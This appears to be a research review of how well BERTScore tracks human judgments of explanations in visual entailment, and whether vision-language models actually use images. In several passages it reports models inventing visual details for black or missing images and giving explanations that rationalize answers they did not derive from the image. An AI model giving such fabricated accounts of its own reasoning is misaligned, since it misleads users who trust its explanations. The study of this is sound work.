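Some of the disagreement between BERTScore and people comes from the ratings, which average three people's opinions and so contain noise that no metric can predict. The task is also ambiguous. When three of the researchers labelled 100 e-SNLI-VE items themselves, all three agreed on only 54. As a rough correction, if half of the variation in the ratings were noise, the correlation with noise-free ratings would be about 0.189 / √0.5, or 0.27, which is still low.

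Sampling only correctly answered items may also have removed many of the worst explanations, and a narrower range of quality usually lowers a correlation. But researchers normally report explanation scores only for correctly answered items, so the low correlation applies to how they use the metric.

### When people prefer the model's explanation

Scoring by similarity assumes that the reference is about as good as an explanation can get, but the e-SNLI-VE references often aren't that good. In the *e-ViL* ratings, about 17% of the judgments of those references were "no" or "weak no". The researchers also checked 535 examples by hand and estimated that a quarter of the explanations in the training set were bad, even after filtering. The reference for the kite photograph is "construction site is different from the beach", so a model would have to write exactly that to get a perfect score.

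Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*, tested what happens when a model's explanations are good enough to compete with the references. They fine-tuned OFA, a model that other researchers had trained on many image-and-text tasks, and named the result OFA-X. It writes its answer, then the word "because", then the explanation. At least five people rated each item, following a procedure close to Kayser and colleagues' but with an added question about which of the two explanations they preferred.

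| Dataset | Preferred the reference | Preferred OFA-X | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 31.1% | 43.9% | 25.0% |
| e-SNLI-VE | 34.0% | 41.1% | 24.4% |
| VCR | 53.4% | 26.4% | 20.2% |

People preferred the model's explanations more often than the references on two of the three datasets. BERTScore cannot show when an explanation is better than its reference, because any departure from the reference lowers the score.

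On e-SNLI-VE, OFA-X had a BERTScore of 80.9 and e-UG, the best model in the original benchmark, had 81.7. People gave OFA-X an average rating of 85.7 out of 100, compared with 68.9 for e-UG. Part of that gap arose because the two studies used different raters, and those who rated OFA-X were more generous. They gave the references 85.0, while the earlier raters gave them 76.2. Relative to the references, e-UG was 7.3 points behind and OFA-X was 0.7 ahead, so OFA-X was still clearly better in the human ratings despite its slightly lower BERTScore.

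Plüster and colleagues' own study has a cleaner comparison. They used BERTScore to choose which size of OFA-X to show to people. On VCR, the 470-million-parameter version scored 79.8 and the 900-million-parameter version scored 79.5, so they chose the smaller one. When people later rated both, the smaller model got 68.9 and the larger one 77.8.

These BERTScores come from DistilBERT, a smaller language model than RoBERTa-large. The difference between OFA-X's 81% on e-SNLI-VE and the 89% that Pitta and colleagues report could therefore be due entirely to the BERTScore settings.

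### What BERTScore is still good for

BERTScore was among the best automatic metrics in the largest study of its kind at the time, so replacing it with BLEU or ROUGE would have made the evaluation worse. It also gives the same score for the same texts and settings, whereas a new group of raters can shift the results by several points, as the two sets of ratings for the e-SNLI-VE references show.

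BERTScore's other big advantage is its low cost. Kayser and colleagues paid between $108 and $117 to have people rate one model on one dataset. That's affordable for a final comparison, but a developer may want to compare dozens of settings during training. Kayser and colleagues considered human ratings far too expensive for that and used BERTScore and several word-matching metrics instead. *ExCritique* (2026), which includes interviews with nine practitioners and researchers, found that explanations are still usually scored automatically, mainly because datasets are large and people in industry need results quickly. One participant said "the most important issue is making sense of the score".

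As with translations, BERTScore should be more dependable for averages than for single explanations, and the *e-ViL* results allow a small check of this. Four models on three datasets give 18 pairs to compare, and BERTScore matched people's choice of the better model in 13 of them (72%). Both ranked e-UG first on VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE. On VCR, BERTScore ranked the model FME first, while people ranked it third.

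The size of a BERTScore difference between models is less informative than its direction. On e-SNLI-VE, the RVT model scored 2.0 points higher than PJ-X, although people rated the two almost identically. e-UG scored only 0.6 points higher than RVT, but people rated it 9.5 points higher.

Recent work on stories also gives some support for using BERTScore to rank systems. *What Comes Next?* (2026) compares 32 configurations of story-generating systems and reports a Spearman correlation of 0.704 between BERTScore and the average score from three language-model judges. BERTScores again covered a much smaller part of the scale, from 8.02 to 9.08 out of 10, while the judges' scores ran from 3.30 to 9.39.

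Language-model judges are an alternative because they can detect a wrong fact or a missing "not" without needing the explanation to resemble a reference, but their ratings may not match people's. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compares three such judges with a user study of explanations written by language models. Two judges' ratings of trustworthiness were strongly correlated (0.862), while the third's had almost no correlation with either. None of the judges' ratings had a statistically significant correlation with the users' ratings, and the highest correlation was about 0.5. The p-values imply that this comparison involved only about a dozen data points, so moderate agreement with users is still quite possible. The disagreement among the judges is a clearer problem, because a developer could get very different results depending on which judge they picked.

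## What happened to the scores when the image was replaced by a black one?

Pitta and colleagues replaced every photograph in the e-SNLI-VE test with a black image. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 Vision's explanations of the labels got slightly higher BERTScores with the black images than with the real photographs. Its explanations after fine-tuning scored higher than both, but the researchers tested the fine-tuned model only with real photographs.

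### The model and the prompts

Llama 3.2 Vision combines a text-only language model with 8 billion parameters with a separately trained component that feeds it information from images. Pitta and colleagues tested it in three ways. In the zero-shot tests, the prompt only described the task. In the few-shot tests, the prompt also contained three or six worked examples, each with an image, a hypothesis and the correct label. They also tested the model after fine-tuning it.

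Most of the zero-shot results come from two prompts that differ only in the order of the labels. Prompt 1 lists them as entailment, contradiction, neutral, and Prompt 2 as contradiction, neutral, entailment. The model labelled 44.5% of items correctly with Prompt 1 and 41.3% with Prompt 2. Both results are poor, because always answering "contradiction" would be correct for 38.8% of the test items (5,721 of 14,740).

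The order of the labels also greatly affected the answers. The model chose entailment for 57% of items with Prompt 1 and for 83% with Prompt 2. It gave the same label in all six possible orders for slightly under half of the items.

Three worked examples raised accuracy to 48.7% at best. With six, accuracy was at most 36.5%, because the model labelled at least 70% of the items neutral.

Fine-tuning helped far more. After one epoch (a single pass through the training data), accuracy with Prompt 1 was 83.3%. Pitta and colleagues compare this with 80.9% for OFA-X, a lead of 2.4 points. The largest OFA-X model that Plüster and colleagues trained reached 82.1%, so the lead over the best OFA-X model is 1.2 points.

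Fine-tuning changed only the language layers, not the vision layers, so the improvement didn't come from better processing of the photographs. The language layers may have learned to make better use of the image information, or to associate certain hypotheses with certain labels. The accuracy figure is compatible with either explanation or a mixture of both.

### How the labels changed

With black images, the model before fine-tuning labelled 36.0% of items correctly with Prompt 1 and 36.9% with Prompt 2. Pitta and colleagues point out that accuracy dropped only slightly when the entire photograph was removed, and they take this as a sign that the model makes only limited use of visual information.

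That conclusion is too strong, at least for Prompt 1, because the labels changed much more than the accuracy did. The share of items labelled entailment rose from 57% to 84%, which means that at least 27% of the labels must have changed when the photographs disappeared. Many of these changes must have swapped one wrong answer for another. The label can depend heavily on the image without being right, and a model that starts at 44.5% has little accuracy to lose. (With Prompt 2, entailment rose only from 83% to 90%, so the totals guarantee a change in just 7% of the labels.)

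A test with randomly cropped photographs shows the same problem with using accuracy to measure visual grounding. With Prompt 1, the model got 34.4% of the cropped items right, which is worse than with no photograph. It labelled about half of them neutral. That's a sensible answer when part of the picture is missing, but neutral is the rarest label in the test set, so giving it lowered the model's accuracy.

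The results for black images also suggest that some hypotheses give their labels away. The model rarely answered "contradiction" with Prompt 1, doing so for 0.79% of items, or about 116. We can estimate how many of these were correct from the F1 score for that label, which was 0.031. (This F1 measures the accuracy of labels and has nothing to do with BERTScore.)

F1 = 2 × correct / (times predicted + times true)

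0.031 = 2 × correct / (116 + 5,721)

correct ≈ 90

So when the model answered "contradiction", it was correct about 78% of the time, twice the rate expected from picking items at random. Since every image was the same, only the text could have helped it choose these items.

### Explanations of a black image

Given a black image and the hypothesis "2 basketball players", the model answered "entailment" and explained that the image showed two people wearing basketball jerseys. For a hypothesis about a man washing dishes indoors, it described a person standing in front of a sink, again with only a black image as input. The correct label for both original photographs was contradiction, so these explanations probably didn't fit the photographs either.

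These explanations are false descriptions of the black image the model received, and nothing in that image could have prompted it to mention the jerseys or the sink. Yet someone who saw only the text would have little reason to doubt them, because they support the model's labels and include the kind of detail people mention when they describe a picture.

The best response to a black image would be to answer "neutral" and explain that the image is black. A model that always did this would have an accuracy of 25.8%, lower than Llama's, and its explanations would look nothing like the human references. A model that makes something up would therefore score higher on both accuracy and BERTScore.

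The table shows the explanations' BERTScores. The last column rescales F1 with b = 0.831, the baseline implied by the example scores in the software's documentation. Pitta and colleagues don't name the model they used, so the rescaling assumes it was the default English one.

| Model and input | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rescaled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, photographs, Prompt 1 | 0.8968 | 0.8869 | 0.8916 | 0.36 |
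| Zero-shot, photographs, Prompt 1 | 0.8549 | 0.8775 | 0.8659 | 0.21 |
| Zero-shot, photographs, Prompt 2 | 0.8574 | 0.8805 | 0.8686 | 0.22 |
| Zero-shot, black images, Prompt 1 | 0.8624 | 0.8798 | 0.8709 | 0.24 |
| Zero-shot, black images, Prompt 2 | 0.8634 | 0.8798 | 0.8714 | 0.24 |

Replacing the photographs with black images raised BERTScore F1 by 0.005 with Prompt 1 and by 0.003 with Prompt 2. I wouldn't conclude from this that the explanations got better, because changing the order of the labels moved the score by almost 0.003 when the model had the photographs, and each result comes from a single run. But the explanations of black images should have scored clearly lower if BERTScore were good at detecting whether an explanation is grounded in the photograph.

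### Could the score have been right?

One objection is that the model may have been so bad at the task that its explanations were no better with the photographs than without them. In that case, their similar BERTScores would have been accurate.

But some of the explanations clearly used the photograph. One hypothesis described a woman "wearing nothing" and sewing her thumb. With Prompt 2, the model explained that the woman was wearing a red and white plaid shirt and operating a sewing machine. The hypothesis doesn't mention a plaid shirt, and with a black image the model could only have got that right by luck. We don't know how common such details were, because nobody rated the two sets of explanations. It would be useful for people to rate both sets while looking at the original photographs.

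It is also unclear which explanations went into the averages. *e-ViL* and the OFA-X study scored explanations only when the label was correct, but Pitta and colleagues don't say whether they did the same. If they scored every explanation, and the labels were about as accurate when the model also had to explain them, nearly two thirds of the explanations of black images supported the wrong label. An average of 0.87 would then be strong evidence against the metric, because it would mean that explanations supporting wrong labels scored highly.

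If the scores include only correctly labelled items, the two averages are hard to compare because they cover different mixtures of items. By the same calculation as before, about 86% of the correct labels for black images with Prompt 1 were entailments, compared with about 68% for the photographs, and explanations of entailments may be easier to match.

Errors in the dataset also make the scores harder to interpret. One item pairs a photograph of a person on a swing with the hypothesis "a plane is flying", and the dataset wrongly labels it entailment. The model's explanations correctly described the swing, but a reference written to support that label would have to say something quite different. An explanation that agreed with the hypothesis might well have scored higher. Errors like this could narrow the gap in scores between explanations that use the photograph and those that don't, though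 the study doesn't estimate by how much.

### What improved after fine-tuning

Scores for black images were about 2 points lower than the fine-tuned model's before rescaling and 12 points lower after it. Pitta and colleagues describe them as "on par with those of the fine-tuned model", which understates the difference. The four models in the original *e-ViL* benchmark differed by at most 2.6 points on this dataset before rescaling. The comparison is rough because the benchmark used a different language model to compute BERTScore, but researchers routinely treat gaps of this size as meaningful.

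Most of the improvement was in precision, which rose from 0.8624 for the black-image explanations from the same prompt to 0.8968. Recall rose only from 0.8798 to 0.8869. The example scores in *bert-score 0.3.13*, the documentation for the BERTScore package, imply almost the same baseline for precision and recall as for F1. After rescaling with these baselines, precision rose from about 0.18 to 0.39, and recall from about 0.29 to 0.33.

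The fine-tuned explanations covered only slightly more of what people had written, but they contained much less additional material.

One possible reason is that the model learned to write in the same short style as the references. Before fine-tuning, it padded its explanations with phrases such as "This visual evidence directly supports the statement that". Its explanation about washing dishes is 32 words long, while the human explanations in the test set average 13.3 words. A model trained to imitate the human explanations would probably learn to leave out the padding, and this would raise precision without adding any information about the photograph.

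A similar pattern appears in the Reddit study by Krishnappa and colleagues, where length accounted for most of the differences in BERTScore between models. Qwen2.5's answers averaged 11.9 words and Llama 3.1's averaged 32.8. Their recall was almost identical, at 88.7% and 88.5%, but Qwen2.5 had higher precision, at 86.7% compared with 84.8%.

This is only a hypothesis about the fine-tuned model, and style may not fully explain its scores. Shorter explanations tend to have lower recall because they contain fewer words that can match the reference. The improvement in content could therefore be larger than the small rise in recall suggests. The fine-tuned model also got nearly twice as many labels right, so more of its explanations presumably supported the right conclusion. Reporting the average length of each set of explanations would be an easy first check.

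### Does the fine-tuned model ignore the photographs?

The black-image result makes it tempting to dismiss the fine-tuned model's explanations as well. But the black images went to the model before fine-tuning, so the study leaves one of the four possible combinations empty:

| | Photographs | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.21 to 0.22 | 0.24 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.36 | not tested |

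The scores of 0.36 and 0.24 differ in both the model and the image used, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from either. If the fine-tuned model still scored about 0.35 with black images, the photographs would contribute almost nothing to its score. If its score fell to 0.24, most of the gain from fine-tuning would depend on having an image. Everything Pitta and colleagues report is compatible with both outcomes.

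Filling in the missing cell would be the most obvious next step, but several other controls would help to interpret the 89.2%:

- **Black images after fine-tuning.** This would show whether the fine-tuned model's score depends on having a normal image.
- **Swapped photographs.** A black image is unlike anything the model saw during fine-tuning, so it might cause strange behaviour. Giving the model a photograph from another item avoids this. If the explanations still matched the original references equally well, the match could not depend on the original photograph.
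- **Fine-tuning without images.** A model that learned the task with photographs may cope badly when they disappear, even if the text contains enough information to do well. Training a model on the hypotheses, labels and explanations alone would show how high a score the text can support.
- **Shuffled references.** This is the same kind of baseline as in the Reddit study. It would be best to shuffle within each label, so that explanations of contradictions are compared with other explanations of contradictions.
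- **One fixed sentence per label.** For example, every contradiction could get the explanation "The people cannot be doing both things at the same time." Its average score would show what a program could achieve by knowing the label and nothing about the particular item.

The first two controls need only another run through the test set with each kind of image, and the last two need no new model output. Only the text-only model requires more training.

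Another experiment could test the style hypothesis directly. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) trained one version of a model on medical images with boxes marking the relevant regions, and another with the boxes shuffled so that they kept the right format but carried no information about location. Researchers could similarly fine-tune a model on reference explanations shuffled between items with the same label. The model would learn how people phrase their explanations, but not how to base them on a particular photograph. If this model's BERTScore rose almost as much as the original model's, most of the improvement would probably come from style.

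None of these controls would establish faithfulness. The fine-tuned model could use the photograph to write its explanation but choose the label from the hypothesis, like the model that labelled the running dogs from the word "sleeping". A large drop in BERTScore with black images would show that the explanation depends on the image, but whether the label does too would need a separate test.

### Do newer models behave differently?

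Llama 3.2 Vision is old by 2026 standards. No one seems to have published a repeat of the BERTScore comparison on a newer model, but several studies have tested what newer models do when an image is missing.

The closest study is *Mirage*, by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026). They asked models 200 questions about images without supplying any, and counted how often the answers neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other recent models did this more than 60% of the time on average. Instructing the models to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate for nearly all of them. Without an image, Gemini 3 Pro gave a licence plate number and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd.

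These were open-ended questions that assumed an image was there, and the models received no image rather than a black one. The models also flagged the missing image more often in their ordinary consumer interfaces. Still, inventing visual details is clearly not limited to one older model. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) gives informal examples of the same behaviour. When asked which of four things was visible in a missing image, GPT-5 chose a person's arm and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall. However, the prompt asked for a single phrase, which left little room to report that the image was missing.

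Newer models can also answer many questions correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 scored 48% without images and 76% with them on MMMU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with images. Guessing among four options would score 25%. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models averaged over 95% on ordinary items when noise replaced the image. They did much worse on items designed to violate common expectations, where knowing what usually appears together doesn't help.

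How a model fails depends on the model and the question. Llama 3.2 Vision agreed with most hypotheses when given a black image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) blacked out parts of images and found that LLaVA erred in the opposite direction. With three quarters of the image hidden, LLaVA was still right 78% of the time, but it missed 39% of the positive cases and gave a false positive in only 5% of the negative ones. We therefore can't infer how vision-language models behave in general from a single test with black images.

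*Mirage Probes* (2026) mentions the hypothesis that the process behind these invented descriptions may also operate when an image is present. Tests with missing images cannot establish this on their own, nor can they establish that models ignore images they do have.

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, provide evidence that newer models do respond to the inputs they receive. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model had to name a film's genres from either its plot summary or its poster, and predict what it would answer if it had both. Supplying the missing input changed the answer for 70.1% of films in the median case. (Adding or dropping a single genre counted as a change, so some of these changes were small.)

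The models rarely predicted that their answers would change. Across the four tasks, the median predicted rate of change was at most 9.6%. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that cue and retested two of the models, the median predicted rate on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across all the alternative wordings they tried, the actual rate of change was still higher than the predicted rate in 52 of 64 cases.

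Asadi and colleagues also ran the closest experiment to the missing text-only control. They fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On a held-out test, it outperformed the large vision-language models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that they describe as comparable to the reference explanations, and in some cases indistinguishable from them. They don't report BERTScores for these explanations, and radiologists' phrasing may be easier to imitate than the more varied language people use to describe everyday photographs. Training the same kind of model on e-SNLI-VE would test whether the result holds there too.

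## How can a model write a good explanation without using the image?

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model that could explain chest X-rays without receiving them. Doing the same for everyday photographs seems harder because their contents vary much more, but an explanation of a photograph often contains only one or two details that have to come from the photograph. A model can get the rest from the hypothesis or question, the label, and what it has learned about which things usually appear together.

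### Where the words come from

Ambsdorf retrained several versions of e-UG, the best model in the original e-ViL benchmark, each without some of the usual input to the component that writes the explanation. One test item has the hypothesis "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette", and the correct label is contradiction. The full model wrote that a person cannot ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time. A version without image features wrote that nobody can be both "at a diner" and "at a restaurant" at once. A version that received only the label wrote that a man cannot sit and stand at the same time.

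All three explanations have the form "someone cannot do one thing while doing another". The last version shows that the label is enough to choose this form. The hypothesis supplies one of the two activities, so only the other has to come from the photograph. In its place, the version without image features put a near-synonym for "diner", which makes no sense. If it had produced "walking down the street" instead, the explanation would have looked fine to anyone who couldn't see the photograph.

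For entailment, a model can repeat the hypothesis and add a likely detail. Given a hypothesis about a group of people waiting outside, the full model placed them on the sidewalk, while the version without image features placed them in a park, which supports the label equally well.

A model can write some explanations without even guessing what the image shows. For the hypothesis "A dog is playing with a cat", three of the four models in *e-ViL* explained the label "contradiction" with the statement that a dog is not a cat, or that a cat is not a dog.

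In VQA-X, the answer often implies the whole scene. In one example from Kayser and colleagues, the question is "What is the woman in the image doing?", the answer is "surfing", and the human explanation is "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard". Anyone who knows what surfing is could write that explanation without seeing the image. They also mention "Because there is a bed in the room", which would be correct for most photographs that call for the answer it explains.

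These guesses sometimes fail. If the surfer is a dog, an explanation about a person on a surfboard is false. In another VQA-X item, a man is playing frisbee. The human explanation is that he is about to catch one, but e-UG wrote that he is throwing it. Across the four models, people marked 20% of the VQA-X explanations as untrue to the image, about the same share as on the other two datasets. But a wrong verb in an otherwise typical sentence lowers the BERTScore only a little.

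### How e-SNLI-VE makes guessing easier

Most of the people who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI-VE saw captions, not the photographs that later replaced them. Kayser and colleagues found that this swap made some labels wrong, because a photograph contains more information than one caption. For example, the caption "A man and woman getting married" leaves open whether the couple are inside a church, so the hypothesis that they are was labeled neutral. Other captions of the same photograph mention sunlight and an open-air wedding, so the hypothesis is false. When crowd workers looked at the photographs for the neutral items in the validation and test sets, they changed 39% of the labels.

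Simply merging the explanations with photographs also made the explanations worse. One explanation is that "young girl" means the same as "child", and "older man" the same as "old man", but this refers to a caption that the model never receives. Another merely restates a caption about a mother with a baby in a kitchen and equates it with the hypothesis, which doesn't mention the kitchen. In a hand-checked sample of the merged explanations, the researchers rated only 42% as high quality, 22% as correct but clearly not the best choice, and 36% as low quality.

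They used four automatic filters to clean the training set:

- **False neutrals.** A language model compared each neutral hypothesis with all five captions of its photograph. If the captions together pointed strongly to entailment or contradiction, the researchers removed the item.
- **Keywords.** They removed explanations containing terms such as "synonym", "rephrasing" or "another word for".
- **Uncertainty.** They removed items for which the language model's verdict varied a lot from caption to caption, since these often had bad explanations of contradictions.
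- **Similarity.** They removed items whose caption and hypothesis were nearly identical, since the explanation then tended to repeat both.

The table shows what was left after each step. The percentages come from 535 items that the researchers checked by hand.

| After this step | Training items | Wrong labels | Bad explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain merge | 529,505 | 19.3% | 35.7% |
| False neutrals | 481,479 | 13.0% | 31.3% |
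| Keywords | 459,353 | 13.4% | 28.0% |
| Uncertainty | 429,774 | 12.5% | 26.7% |
| Similarity | 401,717 | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The filters removed about a quarter of the items, but by these estimates roughly half of the bad explanations remained. All four filters use only text, so they could catch an explanation about synonyms but could not check whether an explanation had anything to do with the photograph.

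For the neutral items in the validation and test sets, the crowd workers wrote new explanations while looking at the photographs. But they had to highlight the important words in the hypothesis and use at least half of them in the explanation. This rule probably discouraged lazy answers, but it also guaranteed that the references would share words with the hypothesis. A model that repeats the hypothesis will match those words even if it hasn't used the image.

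Kayser and colleagues argue that explanations in e-SNLI-VE depend on the image more than those in VQA-X, because a good explanation of a contradiction has to name something in the photograph that conflicts with the hypothesis. The caption often supplied such a detail, so many reference explanations contain one. A model without the image should therefore lose points on e-SNLI-VE.

### How much BERTScore drops

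In practice it loses very few. These are the BERTScores of three of Ambsdorf's versions of e-UG:

| Input to the explanation component | e-SNLI-VE | VQA-X |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 75.02 | 83.43 |
| Answer and hypothesis or question | 81.19 | 86.61 |
| Answer, hypothesis or question, and image features | 81.56 | 86.37 |

On e-SNLI-VE, adding the hypothesis raised the score by 6.2 points, and adding the image features raised it by another 0.4. On VQA-X, the version without image features did slightly better than the full model. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. When Ambsdorf retrained the full model, its VQA-X score was 0.6 points lower than its creators had reported.

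One of the controls that would help to interpret the fine-tuned Llama model's score is a single fixed sentence for each label, and the answer-only version is close to that. On e-SNLI-VE, which has only three labels, the answer-only version reached 92% of the full model's BERTScore with "A man is a person" as its explanation for entailment. It did even better on VQA-X, which has 3,129 possible answers, because it is far easier to guess the expected explanation from "surfing" than from "contradiction". The fixed sentences did much worse on METEOR, scoring 8.75 on e-SNLI-VE compared with 19.24 for the full model. But METEOR, like BERTScore, barely distinguished the full model from the version without image features, which scored 19.15.

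Kayser and colleagues had already found something similar when they trained GPT-2, a language model that cannot process images, to write explanations from only the question or hypothesis and the answer. GPT-2's BERTScore on e-SNLI-VE was 81.1, higher than the scores of PJ-X (79.1) and FME (79.7), two models that do receive image features. It also beat both on VQA-X and scored between them on VCR. e-UG outscored it on all three datasets, but by only 0.1 to 1.7 points.

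The models in these experiments lacked the image only while writing the explanation. They received the answer as text, and in Ambsdorf's versions it came from a component that had processed the photograph. The scores also exclude items with a wrong answer. An answer that the hypothesis is false, or that the sport is tennis, already contains information about the photograph, so the image still contributed to the explanation through the answer.

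The blind versions' explanations could not reflect how the image led to that answer, because the component that wrote them received no information from the image beyond the answer. Ambsdorf describes these explanations as rationalizations of the answer. If one of them named the right part of the photograph, it would do so by chance, and BERTScore would score it as highly as a faithful explanation.

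### What people notice

Nobody asked people to rate the explanations from these blind models. The closest case is RVT, which Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (2020). That paper combined GPT-2 with several kinds of visual information, including recognised objects and descriptions of likely events in a scene, and found that GPT-2 benefited from visual input. The version in the e-ViL benchmark gets only a list of objects detected in the image.

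People gave RVT's explanations an average rating of 62.8 out of 100, compared with 59.2 for PJ-X and 60.1 for FME. RVT did better on VQA-X and VCR, while the three models were about level on e-SNLI-VE. A list of objects does give a model useful information. If it includes a surfboard, the model has most of what it needs to explain "surfing". But PJ-X and FME had richer information about the image and still did worse on average, probably because they use older, less capable components to write their explanations. Kayser and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 can learn to write convincing explanations "without much anchoring on the image".

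Comparing RVT with e-UG gives better evidence of the image's value, because both use GPT-2 to write their explanations. RVT gives GPT-2 a list of object names, while e-UG gives it detailed features of the image regions. People marked 15.9% of e-UG's explanations as untrue to the image, compared with 20.4% of RVT's, and rated e-UG's explanations 5.7 points higher on average. The two models' BERTScores on e-SNLI-VE were nearly the same.

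This suggests that better use of the image makes explanations more accurate in ways that people notice but BERTScore mostly doesn't capture. However, e-UG also has a different component for choosing the label, and people rated the two models on partly different items, so this isn't proof. Having people rate Ambsdorf's versions with and without image features would be a cleaner test. In some examples that Ambsdorf examined, the version without image features added details with no basis in the image or the hypothesis, which the automatic scores did not reflect.

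### Can the text supply the label too?

If a model could also get the label from the text, it might produce its entire output without using the image. This is a real possibility for many items, since Gururangan and colleagues' classifier labelled 67% of SNLI items correctly from the hypothesis alone.

In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tested whether stronger models benefit from the same cues. They compared 276 "easy" SNLI hypotheses with 285 "hard" ones that lack obvious cues. A fine-tuned text model and GPT-4o were both considerably less accurate on the hard ones, even though GPT-4o was also given images generated from the captions. This is what we would expect if GPT-4o sometimes relied on the wording of the hypothesis despite having an image, though the hard items may also be more difficult for other reasons.

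A better test is to train the same model with and without images. *Understanding Figurative Meaning through Explainable Visual Entailment* (Saakyan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) does this with V-FLUTE, a dataset of 6,027 images with captions, labels and explanations. The images or captions involve metaphors, similes, idioms, sarcasm or humour, and each label is either entailment or contradiction. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, on the real images and another on white squares. The black-image study, which used a different dataset, lacked this kind of control.

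The copy trained on real images had an F1 score of 72.8 for its labels, compared with 64.8 for the copy trained on white squares and 49.8 for random guessing. The images therefore added 8 points, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.002), but the captions alone added 15 points over guessing.

One reason may be how the researchers built the dataset. In the sarcasm portion, the contradicting captions are sarcastic posts from an older dataset, and the entailing captions are GPT-4's non-sarcastic rewrites of those posts. A model could learn to tell them apart by style. On this portion, a LLaVA model trained on both V-FLUTE and e-SNLI-VE scored 85.4, while two human experts averaged 68.9. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have picked up misleading patterns during fine-tuning.

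They also calculated stricter versions of F1, in which a label counts as correct only if its explanation is similar enough to the reference. They measured similarity by averaging BERTScore and BLEURT.

| Training images | Labels only | Similarity of at least 53 | Similarity of at least 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 72.8 | 60.7 | 47.1 |
| White squares | 64.8 | 53.3 | 39.4 |

The gap stays between 7 and 8 points as the requirement gets stricter, whereas it should widen if the image mattered mainly for the explanations. At the lower threshold, the two models keep 83% and 82% of their original F1, and at the higher one they keep 65% and 61%. The image helped the model choose the right label, but the explanations that came with right labels were almost as similar to the references when the model had no access to the image.

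Another way to find out what training on photographs adds is to train without them but test with them. Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022) did this in *I can't believe there's no images!* with a method called CLOSE. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn a photograph and its caption into similar vectors. During training, the model received a caption's vector and the hypothesis, and at test time it received the photograph's vector in place of the caption's.

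The swap is imperfect because vectors for photographs and captions lie in different regions. A photograph and its own caption had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, while two unrelated captions had 0.35. Adding random noise to the caption vectors during training made the model less sensitive to this difference and raised its accuracy on visual entailment from 68.2% to 75.9%. The same model trained on photographs reached 77.7%.

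CLOSE shows that a model can learn nearly all of the task from text, as long as it gets a decent representation of the image when it chooses a label. This doesn't show that the photograph is unnecessary, and CLOSE doesn't write explanations. But it does mean we can't take a large gain from fine-tuning on photographs as evidence that the model has got better at interpreting them. This fits with Pitta and colleagues' result, since their fine-tuning left the vision layers of Llama unchanged.

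### Does fine-tuning make models rely on the right evidence?

Fine-tuning normally rewards a model for the right output, however it arrives at it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the consequences for image classifiers. They used heatmaps to estimate which parts of an image a model had relied on, and counted the evidence as valid if at least half of the heatmap's total intensity fell on the object.

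On average, fine-tuning all of a model's layers raised accuracy from 54% to 82%, but the share of correct predictions with valid evidence fell from 71% to 67%. Two other fine-tuning methods lowered that share to 65% and 68%.

These percentages make fine-tuning look worse than it is. For one version of CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, we can work out the shares of all images:

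| | Correct, valid evidence | Correct, invalid evidence | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 55.1% | 8.2% | 36.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 67.4% | 13.8% | 18.8% |

Correct predictions with valid evidence and those with invalid evidence both became more common after fine-tuning, but those with invalid evidence increased faster. Wang and colleagues also found that when a model focused on the object, it was more likely to be right after fine-tuning than before. So fine-tuning taught the models something useful about the objects as well as some shortcuts.

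"Invalid" evidence here still comes from the image. A model that recognises surfing from the waves is using the photograph, even if it makes little use of the surfer. The study also depends on accurate heatmaps, and it didn't involve written explanations.

A study with the same main title, *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026), does include written reasoning. It tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on 400 medical questions. One was the original model. The other two were trained further with rewards for correct answers to medical questions, one with images and the other with text alone. Each version answered every question with the right image, with a grey image, and with an image from another question.

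Training with images raised accuracy only from 56.5% to 58.8%, or nine more correct answers out of 400. The share of answers that changed when the model was given the wrong image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. That share did not fall for the model trained on text alone, which changed 50.0% of its answers.

Unchanged answers after an image swap don't establish Zafar and colleagues' claim that these answers "ignore image content entirely". If the question is whether an organ looks normal, "yes" can be correct for two different scans. A model that used every image would still repeat some answers, and the study doesn't estimate how many. Comparing the model versions is more informative because they were all tested on the same questions and swaps.

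The written reasoning usually sounded as if the model had looked. After training with images, 70% of responses described something in the image that the question hadn't mentioned. In 61% of those cases, the answer stayed the same when the image changed, compared with 54.5% for the original model. (Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a summary for general readers, says that 38% to 43% of the visual claims had this problem. Those figures are actually shares of all responses, including the ones that made no visual claim.)

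A model's description of an image can be true, and may well have come from the image, even if its answer stays the same when the image is replaced. In one example, the model trained on text alone was asked whether the liver was normal, and it said yes when it had the correct abdominal scan. When the researchers replaced the scan with a chest X-ray, the model wrote that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, but still concluded that the liver appeared normal.

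## Do the label and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input?

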